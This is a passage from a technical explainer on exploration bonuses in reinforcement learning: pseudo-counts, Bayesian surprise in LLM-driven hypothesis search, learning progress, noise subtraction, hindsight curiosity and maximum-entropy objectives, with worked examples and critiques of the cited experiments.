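In an environment with few states, an agent can count its visits to each one. Uncertainty about a state typically shrinks as 1/√N after N visits, so a common bonus is β/√N. Counting fails when states rarely repeat exactly. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker whose states and actions consist of 26 numbers. Dividing each number's range into ten bins would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

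*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* derives a substitute from a density model, which gives each state a probability of occurring, regardless of what came before. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model behaved like a table of counts, there would be a count N̂ and a total n̂ such that

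ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 0.020 to 0.030, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice before. If the probability rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is 19.6. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a high count even if the agent has never seen that exact image.

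The link to information gain goes through the prediction gain, PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ, which is the fall in the state's surprisal. Suppose the density model is a weighted mixture of simpler models, none of which lowers a state's probability after training on it. The information gain IG is the divergence between the mixture's weights after and before the update. Then

IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂

The left inequality holds because the update shifts weight to the models that predicted the state well. This shift alone raises the state's log-probability by at least IG, and any learning within the simpler models adds to the increase. The right inequality holds because ln(ρ′/ρ) is at most ρ′/ρ − 1, and dividing that bound by 1 − ρ′, which is less than 1, increases it to 1/N̂.

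Button D, whose uniform prior is a mixture of coins, provides a check. One head raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, so the information gain is 0.193 nats and the prediction gain is 0.288 nats. The pseudo-count is 1, because a uniform prior acts like one earlier head and one earlier tail.

Bellemare and colleagues use this to argue against information gain. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus that stays below β/N fades too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour in the worst case. When the pseudo-count equals the true count, information gain stays below 1/N. After a hundred visits, it is at most 0.01, while the bonus 1/√N is still 0.1. This result concerns guarantees and doesn't show that information gain does worse on ordinary tasks.

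In their tests, the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million. They also changed how the learner computed its returns, which improved results both with and without the bonus.

Like RND, pseudo-counts measure the novelty of a state, so an endless supply of new images can keep the agent watching. How long the agent watches depends on the density model. A model that treats all static as alike will quickly give static a high count, which shrinks the novelty bonus.

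The model's speed of learning also matters. Bellemare and colleagues describe a model that ends up with the correct probability for every state but gives recent observations slightly too much weight. Each new observation then changes the probability too much, the ratio of pseudo-count to true count falls towards zero, and the agent keeps treating familiar states as newer than they are. Aubret and colleagues add that the density model must be powerful, update strictly online and raise the probability of every state it trains on, requirements that are hard to meet in practice. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a bonus can also use the prediction gain directly, but the pseudo-count has stronger theoretical support.

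### AutoDiscovery: a language model's change of mind

Bayesian surprise can also guide a search through hypotheses. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Agents built on a language model propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it on the data, and analyse the result. The system then looks for hypotheses where the evidence changes the model's belief.

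To measure a belief, the system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers. It does this once before the model sees the experiment's result and once after. It starts from a uniform belief about the probability θ that the data support the hypothesis, and it treats each answer like a toss of button D's coin. With k "true" answers before and m after, the beliefs are

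before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)
after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

where Beta(a, b) is a distribution over values from 0 to 1 with mean a/(a + b).

Suppose the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the experiment and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. Its belief moves from Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25, to Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55. The Bayesian surprise is about 2.43 nats.

AutoDiscovery counts a finding as surprising only if the mean belief crosses or reaches 0.5. With 7 "true" answers after the experiment instead of 9, the Bayesian surprise would be 1.28 nats, but the mean would stop at 0.45 and the finding would count for nothing. The reward is simply 1 for a surprising finding and 0 for any other. (The paper calls this reward "surprisal", but it has nothing to do with the probability of an observation.)

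A tree search chooses what to test next. Each node is a hypothesis, and the model proposes its "children" after reading the earlier experiments on that branch. The search favours the node H with the highest value of

share of surprising findings in H's branch + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

where N counts visits and C sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely visited. A node gains new children only as its visits increase, so the search spreads out before it commits to one branch.

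Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per run and 30 answers per belief. The number of surprising findings was 5 to 29% higher than with the other search methods, and the system did best on 17 of the datasets. All the methods used the same reward, so this comparison tests the tree search, not the choice of Bayesian surprise.

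A separate study compared four search rewards. Annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering rated 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three annotators rating each one. They found 67% of the hypotheses from the Bayesian-surprise search surprising, compared with 11% from a search that asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, and 15% and 21% from searches that asked it about interest and usefulness. But the annotators rated the results of all four searches about equally interesting and equally useful.

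The method is also only loosely Bayesian. The formula treats repeated answers from one model as independent pieces of evidence, which they are not. With 30 samples in the same proportions as the worked case, the surprise rises from 2.43 to 7.58 nats, though neither the model nor the data have changed. The final mean is roughly the average of the model's answers before and after the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues defend this explicit averaging with a test on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. The model's initial belief was 0.96. After it received 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts, its answers alone gave 0.51, as if the initial belief no longer counted, while the explicit update gave 0.74.

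In February 2026 they revised the method. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. The reward is now the change in mean belief instead of the KL divergence, and it varies continuously instead of being 0 or 1.

### Beliefs that keep up with the evidence

Another fault of the original AutoDiscovery was that it measured the prior belief in every hypothesis as if the system had found nothing so far. After discovering that larger fish in a dataset live longer, it could earn a second reward for discovering that heavier fish do too. This is like giving a reward of 1 bit for every press of button C.

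Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, first had experts in neuroscience and social science review hypotheses that the system had counted as surprising, alongside similar earlier findings. The experts judged that the earlier findings already informed the answer for 13 of 44 neuroscience hypotheses and 8 of 32 social science hypotheses.

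The remedy was to show the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the average number of surprising findings fell from 85.1 to 53.3, or about 37%. The paper describes that 37% as spurious, but it is a net figure. The new priors removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, so seeing earlier findings sometimes moved the model away from the eventual answer.

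One might expect that putting the corrected surprise into the reward would fix the search, but this alone made almost no difference. The search scores a branch by its past findings, and it still picked at random among the hypotheses waiting to be tested there. The team therefore changed that choice:

- The search skips a hypothesis if the earlier findings already shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
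- Among the remaining ones, it picks the hypothesis least similar to those already tested.
- It discards near-duplicates as it goes, instead of at the end.

With 500 hypotheses per run, these changes increased the number of surprising findings by 30.6%, about 41 per run, by the corrected measure. The gain was 13.4% over the old search with duplicates removed. The same language model supplied the beliefs for both the filter and the final score, so part of the gain may reflect consistency in the model's outputs.

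### Does a confident agent stop noticing?

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, object that Bayesian surprise makes an agent "stubborn", because each new observation changes its beliefs less as it gathers more data. Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. One such observation would hardly have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so Bayesian surprise would have been small even though the discovery was major.

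Button D shows how far this is true. After 98 heads in a row, a tail has a probability of 1/100 and a surprisal of 6.64 bits, but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.60 bits. The longer the run of heads, the higher the surprisal of the first tail, but its Bayesian surprise never exceeds 0.61 bits. This is still about twice the Bayesian surprise of the first press, so the tail does change the agent's beliefs.

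A small update is right for an agent that is certain the coin never changes. If the coin might have changed, the agent's model should include that possibility, as the model of abrupt changes behind Bayes factor surprise does. The tail would then shift a lot of belief to the hypothesis that someone swapped the coin. Similarly, a physicist who considers it possible that a particle belongs to an unknown kind will change their mind about this particle, even if their belief about the familiar kinds does not change. The fault is in the set of hypotheses rather than the measure, but this is only a partial defence of the measure in practice, because nobody can list every hypothesis in advance.

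The problem is severe in AutoDiscovery. Suppose the model answers "true" 30 times out of 30 before an experiment. Because the update averages the two sets of answers, even 30 answers of "false" afterwards bring the mean down only to 0.5. A single remaining "true" would stop the finding from counting, so the system can hardly detect refutations of the model's firmest beliefs.

Wang and colleagues propose to track the data instead of the beliefs. Their system chooses inputs x, observes outputs y, and estimates the mutual information between them from the data so far. Mutual information surprise is the change in this estimate after m new observations:

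MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

They derive a range that should contain the change, with a chosen probability, if the true relationship is as strong as before. A value above the range suggests the system has discovered something or noise has fallen. A value below it suggests the system is repeating itself or noise has risen. The measure fell below the range when the system sampled one known point a hundred times, and again when random digits replaced the outputs. Surprisal has no such lower limit to indicate wasted effort.

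The evidence against Bayesian surprise is weaker than it looks, because the experiments used postdictive surprise, which measures the change in the forecast rather than in the belief. Adding the new method to four sampling strategies cut the average error by 24 to 76% in a simulated task of mapping pollution while new sources kept appearing. But the method also lets the system split off and drop old data when the process seems to have changed. That ability helps by itself in a changing environment, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the new surprise measure.

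### Does a large shift mean the agent has learned?

Bayesian surprise measures how far a belief moves, regardless of whether it moves towards the truth. If button D's coin is fair, the agent still earns 0.279 bits for the first press, although its forecast moves from the correct 1 in 2 to 2 in 3. Under the agent's own beliefs, updates improve its forecasts on average, but this is not guaranteed when its prior or model is wrong.

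The danger grows when a system searches for large shifts in belief, because errors also cause them. Suppose a model rates 100 hypotheses as probably false, but 5 are true. A statistical test that detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones will, on average, support 4 true hypotheses and 4.75 false ones, so more than half of the surprises would be mistakes. Surprises in the other direction are no more reliable, because an experiment can fail to support a true hypothesis when the dataset is too small. Most surprising findings in AutoDiscovery were in this direction, lowering the model's confidence in hypotheses it had rated as probably true.

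For one dataset, annotators checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments and found about 98% valid and correctly implemented. This rules out many programming errors, but a correct analysis can still find a pattern that arose by chance. An agent can catch such mistakes only by testing its updated belief on data it did not use for the update.

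## Learning progress and the subtraction of noise

Prediction error takes little compute, but it mixes noise with model error. Information gain separates the two, but it requires the agent to maintain a belief over all the weights of a network or to compare several networks. Three methods that need less compute keep the prediction error and try to remove the noise from it. The first rewards the fall in the error, the second subtracts the error that noise is expected to cause, and the third determines after each event which part of it could not have been predicted.

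### From error to improvement

In the corridor with the flickering light, the expected squared error is 5 on the first visit (4 from the model and 1 from the light) and 4.24 on the second, and it eventually settles at 1. An agent rewarded for the fall in this error gets 0.76 for the first improvement, less for each one after that, and 4 in total. The light adds 1 to the expected error on every visit, so its contribution cancels when one visit's error is subtracted from another's.

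In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) calls his original reward optimistic because it assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. His 1991 revision added a second network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets, but these hardly changed its parameters in the long run, so the second network learned to expect no change there. A 1995 version measured the change as the KL divergence between the predictor's distributions after and before an observation, a quantity later called Bayesian surprise.

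The 2008 paper restates the idea in terms of data compression. A good forecast allows a short code, since an observation with a surprisal of 3 bits takes about 3 bits to store. The agent keeps its whole history and receives

reward = bits needed to encode the history with the old model − bits needed with the new model

This quantity is known as compression progress. An agent in permanent darkness makes none because its record of observations is already compressed as far as possible, and an agent in front of white noise makes none because no model can compress the record. Schmidhuber therefore rejects surprisal as a measure of what is interesting. The agent earns a reward only from data with a regularity it has not yet found.

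The first press of button C saves 1 bit, and a press of button B saves nothing. One head from D reduces the code length for that head from 1 bit to 0.585, a saving of 0.415 bits. This overstates the agent's progress, because the agent scores its new forecast on the same toss it learned from. Under its updated beliefs, the agent expects the new forecast to save only 0.082 bits on the next toss.

A large network can memorise the static it has already seen, which would count as learning progress even though the next frame is as unpredictable as ever. One remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the model as well as the data, so that memorising random bits does not reduce the total. Another is to score the model only on observations it has not trained on.

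Which regularities can produce learning progress also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a short program can compute but which looks random to any simple statistical predictor. A screen showing those digits would give no lasting reward to an agent with such a predictor, but it would reward one that could search for programs.

### Progress within a region

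Re-encoding a lifetime of observations after every update takes a lot of computation, so practical systems compare recent errors instead. This comparison can be misleading when the agent moves between places. Suppose the average error is 9 beside a noisy machine and 1 in a quiet hallway, and the agent can improve neither. Each time it walks from the machine to the hallway, its error falls by 8, so it appears to have learned something. The walk back looks like a loss, but an agent that ignores negative progress can keep earning rewards by walking back and forth between the two.

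*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) avoids this problem with a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The method divides the situations a robot can meet into regions, gives each region its own predictor, and measures how fast the predictor's error falls. By this measure, neither the machine nor the hallway shows any progress. The robot seeks situations that are neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. As it masters one kind, its activities become more complex without anyone setting a curriculum.

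The result depends on how the regions are drawn. If one region contains both the machine and the hallway, the false progress returns. If the regions are very small, the robot needs many visits before it can estimate progress in any of them. Camera images make both problems worse because they can be divided in so many ways.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced, replaces the regions with a second neural network. The first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The agent repeats these steps:

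1. It acts, observes the result, and computes the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error (MSE) over all the values in the observation.
2. It stores the transition in a replay buffer and the log error in a short queue, which held about a hundred entries in the experiments.
3. It receives the intrinsic reward, which is zero until the queue is full.
4. At regular intervals, it trains the dynamics model on the buffer and the error model on the queue.

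The reward is

intrinsic reward = g(o, a) − ln MSE

where g(o, a) is the log error that the error model expects from the previous dynamics model after observation o and action a, and MSE is the current model's actual error. The agent computes this before training on the new observation, so memorised observations earn nothing. If updates are frequent, the queue mixes errors from several earlier versions of the dynamics model, and the reward then measures progress over more than one update.

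When an agent watches a noisy screen, the average reward is nonzero at first because the model can still learn the static's average picture. Once both terms settle at the log of the noise, the average reward falls to zero.

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional drop in error. Halving the error gives a reward of 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. The agent therefore gets little reward for learning a pattern hidden in noise. If the noise has a variance of 100 and learning the pattern lowers the error from 104 to 100, the total reward is only 0.04. Without noise, the agent can keep collecting reward after the remaining error is too small to matter. In the corridor without the flickering light, each visit multiplies the squared error by 0.81, which gives a reward of 0.21 per visit for as long as the error keeps shrinking. A real network stops improving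 at some point, which limits this problem.

### What the theorem proves

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* links this reward to information gain with a theorem about an idealised version of the method. Let θ be the model's weights, p(θ) the agent's belief about them before it sees a dataset of n observations, and θ* the weights that fit the data best. The idealised reward is

r = average of ln MSE(θ) under p(θ) − ln MSE(θ*)

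The proof assumes that the noise is independent and Gaussian, and that the log-likelihood of the data is −c ln MSE(θ) plus a constant. The second assumption holds exactly, with c = n/2, if each model's noise variance is set to its own mean squared error. Under these assumptions, c times the reward equals the log-likelihood of the best fit minus the average log-likelihood under the old belief.

Information gain (IG) is the average log-likelihood under the new belief minus the log of the data's overall probability. The best fit is at least as good as the average under the new belief. By Jensen's inequality, the log of the overall probability is at least as large as the average log-likelihood under the old belief. The reward therefore subtracts a smaller number from a larger one, and

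r ≥ (2/n) × IG

The reward is also zero exactly when the information gain is zero, provided that the likelihood varies with the weights and differs for different values of MSE(θ).

The paper describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, and the reward can be larger for an agent that learns less. Suppose one agent is 90% sure of a model that turns out to fit, and gives the remaining 10% to a model whose error is 22,000 times as large. After twenty observations, its reward is 1 and its information gain is about 0.11 nats. Another agent splits its belief equally between the right model and one with 2.7 times the error. Its reward is only 0.5, but its information gain is 0.69 nats.

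A second theorem explains why the reward uses an expected earlier error. A simpler design would save the old network and run it on the new observation. In the idealised setting, this corresponds to replacing the average over p(θ) with a single θ. According to the paper, the reward can then be negative even when the information gain is positive. That can't happen if θ* is the best fit, because no θ has a smaller error. The case for averaging still holds, because the single θ might be the best fit, which would give a reward of zero despite a positive information gain.

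It is less clear that the argument applies to the algorithm, because the theorem averages over a belief about the weights, while the algorithm has a single dynamics model and averages over recent observations.

### Progress that is too small, or false

Saving the old network lets the agent detect progress with far fewer observations, an advantage the theorem leaves out. After ten visits to the flickering corridor, the next update lowers the expected squared error by 0.09. Suppose the agent knows the old average error exactly and compares it with the new network's error on each observation. The flicker gives these comparisons a standard deviation of 1.9, so the agent would need about 1,700 observations to distinguish the progress from zero at two standard errors. If it instead ran both networks on each observation, the flicker would affect both errors almost equally. The standard deviation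 of their difference would be only 0.14, and about nine observations would be enough.

LPM compares a smoothed old error with a single new one, so it resembles the first case. Noise is less of a problem with images, because the error averages over thousands of pixels and independent fluctuations largely cancel. They don't cancel when the whole picture changes at once. The noise can then hide slow progress on a hard task, and the agent may give up on something it could have learned.

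Forgetting causes the opposite error. Suppose the dynamics model learns a corridor, then trains on other rooms for so long that it forgets the corridor. When the agent returns, the model relearns the corridor and the agent earns the same reward again. The forgetting should have reduced the agent's reward, but it happened while the agent was elsewhere, and the agent measures its error only on what it is currently observing. By the time it returns, the short queue no longer contains any errors from the corridor. In principle, an agent could keep earning reward forever by alternating between two places, relearning each one while forgetting the other.

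Compression progress over the whole history avoids this fault, because a model that forgets the corridor needs more bits to encode the old visits, so the reward immediately turns negative. LPM trains its dynamics model on the full replay buffer, which makes forgetting less likely but still possible.

### Subtracting the expected noise

The aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues do not wait to see whether the error falls. Their network has two outputs, a prediction μ for each value in the next observation and a variance v, which says how far off the prediction is likely to be. For an actual value s, the network minimises

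loss = (s − μ)² / 2v + (λ/2) ln v

With λ = 1, this is the surprisal of a Gaussian forecast, apart from a constant. A large v shrinks the first term but raises the second, so the network should admit to a large variance only where its errors are in fact large. The reward, averaged over all values in the observation, is

intrinsic reward = (s − μ)² − ηv

where η sets how much of the predicted variance the agent deducts. The design draws on a theory in neuroscience that the brain signals expected uncertainty with the chemical acetylcholine.

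For a given μ, the v that minimises the average loss is the average squared error divided by λ. An agent that has learned this v deducts η/λ times the average squared error, so the subtraction is exact only if λ and η are equal. For the tests on Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set λ to 1 and η to 2, so such an agent deducts twice the noise, and random pictures bring a penalty. In the small grid worlds, λ was 0.1 and η was 1, which deducts ten times the error, and the agent counted negative rewards as zero.

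More seriously, v fits the total error, including the part due to ignorance. Suppose a lit lamp is coded as 1 and a dark one as 0. Before the first press of button C, a forecast that reflects the agent's ignorance has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Either outcome gives a squared error of 0.25, so with λ = η = 1 the reward is zero, as it is for the fair coin. Predicting the variance therefore doesn't help the agent tell the two buttons apart. The method finds new places only because a neural network tends to be overconfident there. If the variance output learns faster than the prediction, the agent will treat a hard but learnable pattern as noise.

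If the variance output learns slowly, the agent seeks out noise in the meantime. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may be imprecise and that variance estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, which an exploring agent keeps encountering.

Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and had no agent. Given an image of a 0, the network had to predict the same image, and given a 1, it had to predict a random digit from 2 to 9. With plain squared error, the reward stayed much higher for the random transitions. The AMA network learned to predict a high variance for them, and the rewards for the two kinds of transition became equal.

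In the grid worlds with four or six rooms, the noisy action hardly affected the AMA agent, though it had held back the prediction-error agent. The two agents are closely comparable because they used the same learning algorithm and differed mainly in the variance output. But the researchers had tuned both on the six-room world, and the result there depended on λ.

In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an AMA agent that predicted pixels beat ordinary pixel prediction, RND and inverse-model features when one action produced random photographs. Without that action, it did worse than all three, though only slightly worse than ordinary pixel prediction. Deducting noise therefore does not fix the other weaknesses of predicting pixels. In a test of only three runs, the researchers added the noise deduction to inverse-model features in Bank Heist, and the agent's car covered more of the maze but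 scored fewer points because it no longer kept resetting the banks.

### Explaining the noise afterwards

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) argue in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the reward should depend on how well the agent can explain an outcome after the event. They give the example of a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but it follows with certainty once they know that the die showed another number. A person who did not know the rules would find the outcome puzzling even in hindsight.

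Any random transition from state x to state x′ can be written as x′ = f(x, a, z), where f is deterministic and z contains all the chance involved. The agent never observes z, so it learns to reconstruct it with three networks:

- The generator looks at x, a and the actual outcome x′ and produces a hindsight vector z.
- The reconstructor receives x, a and z and tries to reproduce x′.
- The critic checks whether z contains information about x and a.

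The reward for a transition is

intrinsic reward = (1/λ) ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + ln [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

where λ weighs the two terms (it is unrelated to the λ of AMAs). The first term falls only if z contains everything that was unpredictable. The second is zero on average if z is independent of the state and action, which stops z from containing anything more. Without it, the generator could simply copy x′ into z. The reconstruction would then be perfect from the start, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

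Buttons B and C show how the second term prevents copying. Suppose the agent presses them equally often and C always lights its lamp. If z records whether the lamp lit, it is "lit" every time for C but only half the time for B, so z carries information about the action (0.311 bits on average), and the second term penalizes the agent's networks. The penalty disappears if z records the coin's result when the agent presses B and an irrelevant random bit when it presses C. The reconstructor must then learn without z's help that C always lights its lamp, and the agent is rewarded until it does.

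The probabilities in the second term are hard to compute, so the critic estimates their ratio. It scores how well z fits its own state and action compared with vectors from other transitions in the same batch. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the exact reward is at least the KL divergence of the true transition probabilities from those of the agent's model. The reward falls to zero if the networks can represent the true dynamics and training finds the best solution. In practice, the second term stayed close to zero, so they used it only to train the networks and rewarded the agent for reconstruction error.

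The hindsight method was added to BYOL-Explore, an agent that predicts its own encoding of future observations. In a small maze, moving blocks stood between the agent and four markers. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the second marker, while the hindsight version and RND explored the whole maze. When one action filled the view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly and RND did much worse than before, but the hindsight version explored as well as it did without noise.

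On Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, BYOL-Explore made no progress on intrinsic reward alone, but the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without repeated actions, the two did equally well. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and encoder, and the researchers enlarged BYOL-Explore's prediction network to match, so the comparisons are like for like. They ran each maze and Montezuma's Revenge setting three times. The hindsight agent also mostly did better on a set of ten hard Atari games, but with only one run per game.

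The generator and critic are two extra networks that have to train against each other. If z has too few dimensions, some noise remains and can still trap the agent. If it has too many, keeping z independent of the state and action is harder, which may slow learning. The researchers used 256 dimensions throughout without tuning. They also found signs that some predictable information leaked into z. Any such leak removes part of the reward for things the agent has yet to learn.

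### Head-to-head results

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compared LPM with AMAs and several other methods. On the MNIST transitions, LPM's reward fell to zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 training steps. AMAs took about 400 steps, and until then their rewards for the two kinds differed, which could draw an agent to the noise. EDT, a method that rewards observations unlike those in the agent's recent memory, kept giving the random transitions higher rewards. The number of steps depends partly on how fast each network learns, so the gap between LPM and AMAs may reflect tuning as well as design.

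The three-room maze had 2,176 places to visit, and the results are averages of ten runs. Without noise, EDT visited the most places (1,276), and LPM came close behind. LPM visited the most with the noisy wall (1,434) and with the action that produced random photographs (1,340). Across all three versions, LPM averaged 1,348 places, 95 more than the next-best method. LPM visited more places with the noisy wall than without noise. Noise should not help exploration, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

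The hill-climbing task, on which inverse-model features and RND had performed poorly, gives the clearest results. The table shows the share of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another exploration bonus, based on a learned distance between successive states.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
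| Disagreement among networks | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but LPM explored less than most of the other methods when there was no noise. In the noisy version, it led disagreement by 6 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation across its own runs (14.6 points). The AMA agent did badly even without noise, although Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that their method does little harm when noise is absent. Its settings may not have suited the task, so the table is weak evidence against AMAs in general.

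On Atari games, LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons. When idle actions produced random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down and hardly changed in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest on the ordinary version of Space Invaders but fell to zero with the photographs. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

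Each team ran the tests of its own method, and no experiment here compares all three. The tests of LPM did not include Curiosity in Hindsight, and Jarrett and colleagues did not run AMAs. Both AMAs and Curiosity in Hindsight were tested on Bank Heist, but with different measures. Jarrett and colleagues used the game's score, on which their agent did far better than BYOL-Explore. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how much of the maze the car covered, because the game's trap can inflate the score.

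## Entropy as an objective

Learning progress, noise deduction and hindsight are all meant to keep noise out of an agent's reward. Other methods maximise entropy. Entropy is expected surprisal, so the effect of these methods depends on which event the surprisal refers to and which distribution gives that event its probability.

| Method | Event | Source of the probability | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
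| Maximum-entropy forecasting | The next observation | The forecast | Low surprisal in the worst case |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | The agent's own action | The policy | High surprisal along with high reward |
| State-visitation entropy | The state the agent is in | How often the agent visits each state | High surprisal |
| MaxInfoRL | The agent's action and the next observation, less the noise | The policy and the agent's forecast | High surprisal along with high reward |

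### The forecast with the smallest worst case

Under the physicist E. T. Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, a forecaster who knows only that the true distribution belongs to a certain set should choose the member of that set with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, note that the usual justifications for this principle are often unclear or disputed. They emphasise instead that the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected surprisal, a justification that goes back at least to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

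In the simplest case, a forecaster knows nothing about whether a lamp will light. A forecast of even odds has the highest entropy, and its surprisal is 1 bit whether or not the lamp lights. A forecast of 0.9 for "lit" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits if the lamp lights, but 3.32 bits if it stays dark.

Suppose a display shows 1, 2 or 3, and the forecaster knows only that the numbers average 2.5. The display might show 2 and 3 equally often, or 1 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, or it might follow any mixture of these two distributions. The maximum-entropy forecast gives the three numbers probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and its entropy is 1.30 bits. The surprisals are 3.11, 1.90 and 0.70 bits, so each increase of 1 in the number lowers the surprisal by 1.20 bits. The expected surprisal therefore depends only on the average, which the forecaster knows, so it is 1.30 bits whatever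 the true distribution is.

No other forecast has a lower worst-case expected surprisal than the maximum-entropy distribution. If that distribution is the true one, any other forecast has an expected surprisal of 1.30 bits plus its KL divergence from the true distribution. For example, the forecast (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) also averages 2.5. Its expected surprisal is 0.97 bits if the display never shows 2, but 1.92 bits if it never shows 1.

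The same argument works for any known average, under mild conditions, because the maximum-entropy distribution then has the form p(x) = exp(a + bx), which makes surprisal a straight-line function of x. More generally, Grünwald and Dawid require the set of possible distributions to be closed and convex. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Button C's lamp, for example, either always lights or never does. Both distributions have zero entropy, so maximizing entropy over these two alone would mean picking one wiring and risking infinite surprisal. The safest forecast is even odds, which is in the set only if the set includes mixtures of the two wirings.

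Grünwald and Dawid neither defend nor reject the principle. Guarding against the worst case has its own problems, and maximum-entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating. The result also concerns a forecaster who wants low surprisal, so it gives no reason to reward an agent for entropy. The mathematics, in particular the exponential form, does carry over to reinforcement learning.

### Reward plus policy entropy

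Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy in 2008 to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. In the version that learns from a known reward, the agent maximises the expected sum of

reward + α × H(π(·|s))

where H(π(·|s)) is the policy entropy in state s, meaning the entropy of the agent's choice of action there. The temperature α sets how much entropy counts, and with α = 0 only the reward is left. Policy entropy is the expected surprisal of the agent's own action under its own policy. In effect, an action with probability π(a|s) earns a bonus of −α ln π(a|s).

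Suppose the agent expects a future return of Q(a) from each action a. It has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) [Q(a) − α ln π(a)]

Let Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/α), and let p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. Then Q(a) = α ln p(a) + α ln Z, and substituting this gives

Σ π(a) [Q(a) − α ln π(a)] = α ln Z − α D(π‖p)

The divergence is never negative and is zero only if π = p. The best policy is therefore

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/α)

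which is called the softmax policy, and its value is

V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

This is the soft value of the state. The softmax policy has an exponential form, like a maximum-entropy forecast with a known average, and no other policy with the same average return has higher entropy.

The table shows the result for two actions worth 1 and 0, with entropy in nats.

| α | Probability of the action worth 1 | Probability of the action worth 0 | Average reward | Entropy | Soft value |
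|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 1.063 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |

At α = 1, the agent's average reward falls by 0.269 and its entropy is 0.582 nats. The better action has a surprisal of 0.313 nats and the worse one 1.313 nats, so reward plus surprisal is 1.313 for both. Under every softmax policy, the agent takes worse actions just rarely enough that their higher surprisal offsets their lower reward.

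Over many steps, Q also includes the value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

The agent therefore counts future entropy too, and prefers states in which it will have several good options.

### Random actions and what they find out

The bonus measures the surprisal of the agent's own action, so it doesn't depend on what the agent observes. With no extrinsic reward, an agent facing the four buttons presses each a quarter of the time and earns α ln 4 at every step. It will probably discover button C's wiring by accident within a few presses, but unlike an agent rewarded for information gain, it will then keep pressing C as often as before.

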